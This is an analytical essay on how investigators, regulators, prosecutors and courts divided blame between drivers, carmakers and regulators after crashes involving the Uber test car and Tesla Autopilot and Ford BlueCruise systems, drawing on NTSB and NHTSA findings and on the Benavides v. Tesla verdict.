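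The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter. With Uber no longer a suspect, the conflict of interest was gone, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately. The NTSB likewise found that the road was much easier to see at night than it appeared in the dashboard video.

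Polk decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture. Corporate criminal liability usually requires more than a poor safety culture, so the findings might not have changed her decision. But Polk did not publish her reasons, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered the missing second operator or the disabled Volvo equipment.

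Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She pleaded to an undesignated felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

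Like the NTSB's critics, the prosecution and defence argued over how much of the blame belonged to Vasquez. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. He said a crash had been bound to happen, NHPR reports. The county attorney called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

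Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had the authority and probably the time to brake, so she had more control over the car than the Patriot crews had over their system. But she had no control over the software, the Volvo equipment or the removal of her partner. The NTSB's report also did not protect Uber's reputation, since it mostly criticized the company. The penalties were unbalanced, however, because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least power over how Uber ran its tests.

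Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, laying off Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death. Because of the settlement and Vasquez's guilty plea, no trial court had to decide whether Uber had been negligent in relying on one person to watch the road.

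## What the NTSB found in the Tesla Autopilot crashes

Uber trained and paid its operator in Tempe to watch the road. Tesla owners using Autopilot had much the same job, but with little training and no supervisor. The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something that an attentive driver could have seen. Three of the four drivers died. The NTSB's findings of probable cause differ more than the crashes do.

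### What Autopilot left to the driver

Autopilot was a partial driving automation system, or Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. Its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver had chosen and slowed down for a vehicle ahead, while Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The driver had to watch the road throughout and deal with whatever these features could not handle, including traffic crossing the car's path.

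According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring torque, the twisting force a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. It did not check where the driver was looking. The weight of resting hands was enough to register. If the system detected no torque for a set time, it displayed a message to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime and then a louder one. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The driver could cancel the sequence at any point by touching the wheel, and could do so as often as he liked.

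Tesla set long intervals before the first message. In the version running in the first of the four crashes, the message came after one to five minutes above 45 mph, and later if the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or less, it came only on sharp enough curves.

Steering-wheel torque can be a misleading measure of attention. The system may detect a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, but miss one who is watching the road with a very light grip.

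### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a 40-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model S along US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when a lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him. It was a clear afternoon, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

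The Tesla driver set his cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The car recorded no further input from him. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on but did not respond, because Tesla had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, surveyed about a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic at that time.

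Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time. It displayed seven messages to hold the wheel and sounded the first chime six times, but never reached the louder chime. These numbers fit a driver who touched the wheel for three or four seconds after each warning and then let go. If he did this, he did enough to keep Autopilot running but ignored the instruction in the owner's manual to keep his hands on the wheel at all times.

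Investigators could not establish why the Tesla driver was not paying attention. They found no evidence that he was using his phone or either of his laptops, though the phone and one laptop were too damaged for a conclusive examination. The lorry driver had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but the NTSB could not tell whether it had impaired him. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

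The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the lorry driver's failure to yield, "combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". In the next sentence, the NTSB lists Autopilot's design as contributing to that overreliance, because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. This wording puts the design one step further from the crash than either driver, because it links the design to the collision only through the car driver's overreliance.

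### Foreseeable misuse as a design question

Engineers call it foreseeable misuse when people use a product in a way its maker warned against but could have predicted. The NTSB found two kinds in the Williston crash. The driver stopped watching the road, and he used Autopilot on an unsuitable road. The manual said to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads". Traffic joins and leaves limited-access roads by ramps, but Highway 27A has junctions and private driveways, so vehicles could cross in front of him.

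Tesla could have prevented the second kind of misuse with information the car already had. Autopilot used map data to identify the type of road and set a maximum speed for it. It would go no more than 5 mph above the limit on State Road 24, an undivided road the driver had taken earlier in the trip, but up to 90 mph on Highway 27A. Tesla still left it to the driver to decide whether Autopilot should be on.

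The NTSB's argument starts from the familiar problem that people are poor at monitoring automation. A survey had also found that drivers did not fully understand what advanced systems could do. A carmaker that depends on the driver's constant attention can therefore expect some drivers not to give it. A limit built into the car applies to every driver, including those whom warnings in a manual don't reach. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had already told the government that such systems should "self-enforce" the conditions for their use.

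Board member Christopher Hart put the argument more bluntly in a concurring statement that the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart wrote that Tesla's manual was ambiguous, since Highway 27A is arguably a highway, and that few owners read the manual anyway. He said some look at it only to reset the clock twice a year, while others enjoy finding out how far they can push the car. He thought the name "Autopilot" might lead the public to believe they don't need to pay attention, although airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when their autopilot is on. He called the crash an example of what happens when companies introduce automation "because we can".

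The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers with Level 2 systems (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo) limit the systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged. Better methods existed. Cadillac was about to sell a car with a small infrared camera that tracked the driver's head, and Toyota had put eye tracking in its Lexus cars. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in the limits.

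A reasonable objection to such limits is that they would take a useful feature away from careful drivers on many roads to protect careless drivers who had ignored clear instructions. This objection carries some weight when only the owner is at risk, but much less when people in other vehicles are also at risk, because they never agreed to it.

NHTSA had closed its own investigation of the same crash in January 2017, after finding no defect and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". The Navy had said much the same about Aegis in 1988. NHTSA and the NTSB did not dispute what the car had done, but the NTSB was asking whether the design was good enough for the people who would use it.

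Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in September 2016, a year before the NTSB finished its investigation. Above 45 mph, the first message now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle. Three warnings in a trip made Autosteer unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

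### Culver City, January 2018

The next crash happened on a road where Tesla did intend people to use Autopilot, so the first recommendation would not have prevented it. On 22 January 2018, a Model S in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, hit a fire engine at 31 mph. The fire engine was parked across the lane with its lights flashing, attending an earlier accident. It was empty, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

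The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) uses the car's data to describe the last seconds before the crash. Seven seconds before impact, the Tesla was doing 21 mph behind a large vehicle. Three to four seconds before impact, that vehicle moved right to go around the fire engine. Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, and the emergency braking never activated.

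The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and a rough calculation supports this. Three seconds before impact, the Tesla was about 115 feet from the fire engine. A driver who took a second and a half to react, while the car kept accelerating, and then braked firmly would have stopped about 30 feet short of the fire engine. The actual driver never saw it. He said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or some other device. Phone records ruled out calls and texts in the last minutes but could not show whether he was using an app.

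Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the journey and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds, or about 4% of that time. In the last 14 minutes it displayed four messages and sounded one chime. In the last 3 minutes 41 seconds it detected no hands and gave no hands-off warning. The car had slowed to below 25 mph, and at that speed Tesla's schedule allowed ten minutes with no hands on the wheel before a warning.

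By the time the NTSB reported, Tesla had cut this interval to two minutes. With that change, the first message would have come about 100 seconds before the crash. If the driver had ignored it and the chimes that followed, the car would have begun to stop more than a minute before it reached the fire engine. But he could have cancelled the warnings and the stop by touching the wheel, even without looking at the road.

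His interview complicates Hart's point about the name. He had not read the manual, but a salesman had shown him how to use Autopilot, and he told investigators that the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. He understood the main limitation and still stopped watching. Clearer names and better instructions would probably not have helped him much, which strengthens the case for monitoring drivers.

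This time the NTSB included the car's design in the probable cause. The statement lists the driver's lack of response, due to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, "the Tesla's Autopilot design, which permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task", and the driver's use of the system against the manufacturer's guidance. It does not mention that the car accelerated towards a stationary fire engine.

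Tesla replied in a statement to Fortune (2019) that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and stops working for those who ignore the warnings. Both claims are consistent with what happened in Culver City, where the driver received several reminders and kept Autopilot on by touching the wheel. The NTSB complained that a driver could satisfy the reminders without being attentive, and Tesla did not address this in its statement.

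Tesla also said that owners had driven billions of miles on Autopilot, and that its data showed they were safer than drivers without assistance. That comparison means little unless it accounts for where people use Autopilot, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. In 2017 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to require standard reports of crashes and miles driven with these systems, so that others could make the comparison properly. A later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety controlled for other factors, but it covered Nissan and BMW cars. It found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only features such as collision warning and emergency braking.

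By August 2019 the five other carmakers had replied to the NTSB's recommendation on monitoring drivers, explaining their systems and their efforts to reduce misuse. Tesla had not replied in almost two years.

### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, towards a left-hand exit. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car moved left out of its lane into the gore, the paved wedge between the main road and the exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The battery caught fire. Bystanders pulled the driver out before the flames reached him, but he died in hospital. The Almanac, a local newspaper, described him as a 38-year-old Apple engineer who was probably playing a video game at the time.

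In this case the NTSB's probable cause begins with Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area due to system limitations". The NTSB then cites the driver's failure to respond, which it attributes to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It lists the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing factor because this made it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive.

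The order may reflect a common tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions. Autopilot steered the car at a barrier in Mountain View, while in Williston it only failed to react. Culver City is an exception, because Autopilot accelerated towards the fire engine and the NTSB left that out of the cause. The difference may be that the car in Culver City was accelerating to the 80 mph its driver had set, whereas no driver would have asked to be steered at a barrier.

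The NTSB also explained why the driver's injuries were so severe. An earlier crash had wrecked the crash attenuator, a device that absorbs energy by collapsing, at the end of the barrier. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transport department was slow to repair such equipment. A working attenuator might have saved the driver, regardless of what he or Autopilot had done. The NTSB listed the damaged attenuator as contributing to his injuries, separately from the causes of the crash.

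Tesla took no part in most of this investigation. On 12 April 2018, less than three weeks after the crash, the NTSB told Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it had removed the company as a party because Tesla had released information about the crash before investigators had vetted it. Tesla therefore lost the kind of access that let Uber present its reforms to investigators after the Tempe crash.

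The NTSB still depended on Tesla after removing it from an investigation. In Williston, investigators had needed Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret the car's data because no commercial tool could do it. The NTSB concluded then that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's help. A year after the removal, investigators of the fourth crash still had Tesla's detailed driving data and video from the car, according to Electrek (2020).

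The board adopted its Mountain View findings on 25 February 2020. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that the board issued nine recommendations and warned of insufficient federal oversight. The board addressed the recommendations to NHTSA, the federal workplace safety agency, SAE International and the makers of portable electronic devices, including Apple. It addressed none to Tesla, though the two recommendations from 2017 already applied to the company.

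### Delray Beach, 2019

The fourth crash was almost a repeat of the first. Before dawn on 1 March 2019, a lorry came out of a farm's private road in Delray Beach, Florida, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and began to cross US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph, went underneath, lost its roof, and rolled on for 1,680 feet. The 50-year-old driver had not braked or steered away, and died in the crash.

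The two crashes were so alike that the differences between the NTSB's findings show how far its thinking had moved. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* states the probable cause in nearly the same words as in Williston: the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. But it lists Autopilot's design as contributing to the crash itself, where the Williston report had linked it only to the driver's overreliance. It also lists Tesla's "failure to limit the use of the system" to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying that carmakers had built in such limits.

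These last two factors correspond to recommendations the NTSB made after Williston, when it asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA to check that carmakers did so. When another driver died under a trailer, the NTSB counted Tesla's and NHTSA's inaction as part of the cause. The earlier written warning made it harder for either to say that nobody had foreseen the accident, as a manufacturer or regulator can after a first one.

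| Crash and date of findings | First item in the probable cause | Where Autopilot's design comes in | Is NHTSA named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, September 2017 | Lorry driver's failure to yield | Contributed to the car driver's overreliance | No |
| Culver City, August 2019 | Tesla driver's lack of response | Part of the probable cause | No |
| Mountain View, February 2020 | Autopilot steering the car into the gore | "System limitations" in the probable cause; poor monitoring as a contributing factor | No |
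| Delray Beach, 2020 | Lorry driver's failure to yield | Contributed to the crash, along with Tesla's failure to limit its use | Yes, as contributing |

By 2020 the NTSB had also stopped citing the warnings in Tesla's owner's manual as part of the explanation for a crash, which follows from its view that warnings are a weak safeguard. The Williston and Culver City statements mention that the driver had used Autopilot against the manufacturer's guidance, but the Mountain View and Delray Beach statements do not.

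News reports treated these rankings as blame, despite the NTSB's disclaimer. The electric-car website Electrek reported that the NTSB had found the Delray Beach lorry driver "at fault", with Autopilot as a contributing factor. The Almanac wrote that the NTSB had placed significant blame on Tesla in its Mountain View findings.

### Ford's BlueCruise, 2024

Ford's BlueCruise system came much closer to what the NTSB had asked for in 2017. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es on hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night and killed three people. All three were from the vehicles that the Fords struck, whereas those who died in the Tesla crashes had been relying on Autopilot. Both Ford drivers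 had minor injuries.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The Ford's driver told police he had been following directions to a charging station. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), he spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

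It did so because Ford defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The system had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he needed only to look up briefly. A camera measures attention more closely than Tesla's steering-wheel sensor does, but Ford's threshold lost much of that advantage. A glance was enough to meet Ford's requirement, much as a touch of the wheel was enough to meet Tesla's in the Williston crash.

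BlueCruise's cruise control was also designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford worried that the sensors would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and make the car brake unnecessarily, a concern that had also led Uber to restrict its cars' automatic braking. The manual did not tell owners about this limit. The separate emergency braking system did not respond either.

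The driver in the Philadelphia crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, was much more reckless. She was impaired by alcohol, and perhaps by cannabis, and was probably using her phone. She was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she hit a car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist. Both men died. The NTSB found that the camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. She could also drive that fast with BlueCruise on because Ford did not require drivers to use its speed-limiting feature with it.

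In both crashes, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the NTSB attributed this failure to distraction caused by overreliance. The contributing factors were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's heavy drinking. In Philadelphia, the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to impairment and distraction. The contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of speed control with BlueCruise.

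The NTSB's causal statements have therefore moved back towards blaming the driver. The San Antonio crash is the best comparison with Culver City, because both involved a distracted driver with no sign of intoxication who hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway. The NTSB included the design that let the driver disengage in the probable cause in 2019, but did not list it even as a contributing factor in 2026, although it found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate" distraction. It also left NHTSA out of both causal statements, while criticising the agency's oversight in a large part of the report. In one respect the NTSB now places more blame on the car, because it counts failure to detect a stopped vehicle as a contributing factor, which it did not do in Culver City. It may have treated Ford more gently because Ford had done more to keep drivers attentive, but the findings on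 the camera make that a weak reason for leaving out the design.

The NTSB (2026) used the phrase "automation overreliance" in its press release headline, without identifying either Ford or the drivers as the source of the problem. Its recommendations are clearer about who should act. In 2017 the agency asked carmakers to improve their driver monitoring. It now wants NHTSA to require every new car with partial automation to have monitoring that keeps drivers engaged, and it wants Ford to make its system add up short distractions over a longer period.

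The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require these cars to record what their automation does, because the data from the San Antonio crash were incomplete. One module still held its record of the driver's gaze, stored every fifth of a second. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections and the system's confidence held no data from the crash. Ford suggested that it had lost power. Investigators could therefore describe the driver's last five seconds in detail, but could not determine whether the car had detected the Honda.

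## How regulators and courts divided blame for Autopilot crashes

Regulators and courts examined much the same kind of crash as the NTSB, in which a driver using Autopilot had time to react but did not. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, came to treat the driver's failure to react as evidence against the car, though a prosecutor could use it against the driver.

### From no defect to a recall

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot inquiry in June 2016, seven weeks after the Williston crash, and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) states that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

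NHTSA judged the car largely by comparing it with its rivals. On a test track, neither a Tesla Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a target crossing its path. The agency's survey had found no rival designed to brake for crossing traffic either, so NHTSA did not call Tesla's emergency braking defective.

To decide whether careless driving could point to a defect in the car, NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court ruling on General Motors wheels, which held that a risk from an owner's abuse of a product can be a defect if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. NHTSA ordered Tesla to disclose which kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA called the Williston driver's distraction of at least seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", but concluded that Tesla's safeguards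 appeared to deal with the unreasonable risk. It wrote in a footnote that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind", because many drivers do not read the manual.

NHTSA also stated in the 2017 report that airbag crashes per mile fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. The figure cannot show how safe Autopilot was when it was on, because NHTSA counted all the miles these cars travelled, including those people drove by hand, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the installation.

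Crashes into emergency vehicles prompted another investigation, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. By the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

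- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
- In 145, the car lost grip, usually on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to, and the car left the road.

For the frontal crashes, investigators used video, data recorders and logs to work out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. They could do this for 109 crashes, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results.

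| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

By a rough calculation, a driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. At 70 mph the car covers that distance in 3.7 seconds, so five seconds is enough to stop short of a stationary obstacle. A driver with only two seconds would still hit it at about 62 mph. NHTSA accordingly claimed only that an attentive driver could have made the fastest crashes less severe.

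In the 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In July 2023 a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning lorry in a fatal crash much like the one in Williston seven years earlier.

NHTSA inferred, as the NTSB had, that the monitoring was too weak, because the drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged. Numbers like these could also have supported a finding that the drivers were to blame.

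Crash records alone cannot show whether Autopilot made drivers less attentive than they would otherwise have been. They leave out every occasion when an attentive driver braked in time, so they will always include many inattentive drivers. Crash rates might have helped, but Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. NHTSA said it did not rely on a simple comparison of rates.

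NHTSA's evidence about Autopilot's effect on drivers came from comparing it with rival systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver therefore had a reason to leave the wheel alone. Rivals also used words like "assist" in their systems' names, while "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a highly capable system.

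NHTSA called this combination a "critical safety gap". Drivers expected the system to handle more than it could, and its controls did too little to correct them. The gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and the agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, all those with any version of Autopilot. It conceded that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and promised more effective warnings and less confusion about which features were on. NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked.

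The outcome changed because of new evidence, not a new principle, since NHTSA had already stated the duty to design for inattentive drivers in 2017. In most of the incidents NHTSA reviewed for its first inquiry, the car and driver had less than three seconds to react. By 2024, it knew of dozens of crashes in which they had five seconds or more.

### The Full Self-Driving inquiries

Tesla's Full Self-Driving option also handles navigation, turns and lane changes, but the driver must still supervise it. EA22002 barely covered Full Self-Driving, because NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, including 75 that involved a test version of it.

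In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that this inquiry began with 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By July 2026 NHTSA had upgraded the visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency can seek a recall.

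The red-light inquiry is about how the car drives, whereas EA22002 was about how well the car kept its driver attentive. Better monitoring would not fully address the red-light complaint, because even a driver who is watching the road may have very little time to stop a car that unexpectedly enters a junction.

A driver's actions can suggest that the software did not cause a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA added the crash to the nearly 50 special investigations it had opened since 2016 into Teslas with such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). A month later, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Newsday reported this finding under the headline *Fed probe suggests Tesla's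 self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). In an earlier case, a Florida jury did not clear Tesla of blame even though it had heard that the driver had his foot on the accelerator.

### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S as it left a freeway in Gardena, California. The car ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

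Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash with a partially automated driving system in use. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber operator charged a year earlier, had been supervising a car meant to do all the driving. Riad first pleaded not guilty, but in 2023 he pleaded no contest to both counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence.

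The Tesla driver faced more than seven years in prison. The judge gave him two years of probation and said he could face four years in prison if he broke its terms, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. The sentence also included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. In December a judge ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Fortune (2023) reported the order three days after Tesla filed its recall.

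The recall and the conviction are consistent, since a driver can be grossly negligent in a car whose controls are also inadequate. But a guilty verdict or plea does not record any part Tesla played. A judge who thought the car had contributed could only give a lighter sentence, and the sentence would not show how much the car's role had reduced it. Because Riad pleaded no contest, no jury considered Autopilot's design.

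Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning to drivers who rely on systems like Autopilot. The widow of one victim blamed both Riad and Tesla, but the prosecution could address only Riad's role. She thought probation was too lenient.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

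Her family and Angulo settled separately with McGee and sued Tesla. Tesla refused their offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) describes this as the first verdict against Tesla and suggests it might deter the company from its "blame the driver" strategy.

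Under Florida law, the jury had two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Under both tests, jurors judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019.

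The plaintiffs proposed three design changes. Geofencing, a limit based on location, would have kept Autopilot from working on that road. A camera would have monitored McGee's attention better than a sensor in the steering wheel. Automatic braking would have responded to a vehicle outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla (2025) answered each point in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. It said that in 2019 only one car, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing, while more than 70 models offered driver assistance without it, and that only four cars had cameras facing the driver. It also said that no car's emergency braking could have prevented the crash at McGee's speed, and that the systems of the time responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane.

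Tesla's defence centred on McGee's conduct. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds. In the last 75 seconds the car had given him one audible alert and four visual warnings. He admitted that he would have stopped if he had been paying attention. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause, or at least much closer to 100% responsible than 67%.

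This defence works best against the proposal for automatic braking, since it is hard to fault a car for failing to stop when its driver is pressing the accelerator and no other car could have stopped either. It is weaker against geofencing, because McGee might have been less willing to look away if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, though nobody can prove he would have been. His hands were on the wheel, which also shows how little Tesla's sensor could detect about where he was looking.

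His record of ignoring warnings could count against either side. Autopilot had previously locked him out for failing to keep his hands on the wheel, which suggests that he disregarded instructions but also means that the car had recorded the habit.

Tesla's comparison with the rest of the industry and NHTSA's description of Tesla as an outlier may both be accurate, although they appear to conflict. Tesla compared its features one at a time, and each was common in 2019. NHTSA criticised the combination of weak monitoring with a capable system that drivers could use almost anywhere. Tesla also objected that the agency reached this view five years after the crash.

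#### The evidence on data, marketing and other crashes

The plaintiffs spent much of the trial on Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car. A forensic expert they hired recovered data that the company had repeatedly denied having, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla replied in its motion that nothing had been deleted or corrupted, and that Judge Beth Bloom had rejected the claim of bad faith before the trial. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, because its conduct after the crash had not injured anyone. But she let the plaintiffs argue that this conduct showed the company knew its product was defective. In October 2025, two months after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, according to Electrek.

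Marketing raised a similar problem. Bloom let the jury hear Elon Musk's general statements about Autopilot as evidence of what an ordinary consumer would expect. McGee had not heard the statements and knew that the car would not stop for a stop sign by itself, but the consumer test does not depend on what one driver believed. McGee's knowledge does matter for punitive damages, and Bloom ruled that the statements could not support them.

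The jury also heard about other Autopilot crashes, with an instruction to treat them only as evidence that Tesla knew about them. Bloom excluded the NTSB's opinions and probable cause findings, so the jurors divided the blame without knowing how the agency had ranked it in similar crashes.

#### How 33% became $243 million

Under comparative fault, a court reduces the damages a defendant owes to match its share of the responsibility. The jury put a value on the harm, and the court then ordered Tesla to pay 33% of it.

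| Claimant | Jury's valuation | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon (Benavides Leon's family) | $35 million | $11.55 million | $23.45 million |
| Benavides (Benavides Leon's family) | $24 million | $7.92 million | $16.08 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) notes that McGee was not a defendant, so the judgment does not make him pay his share. He settled separately.

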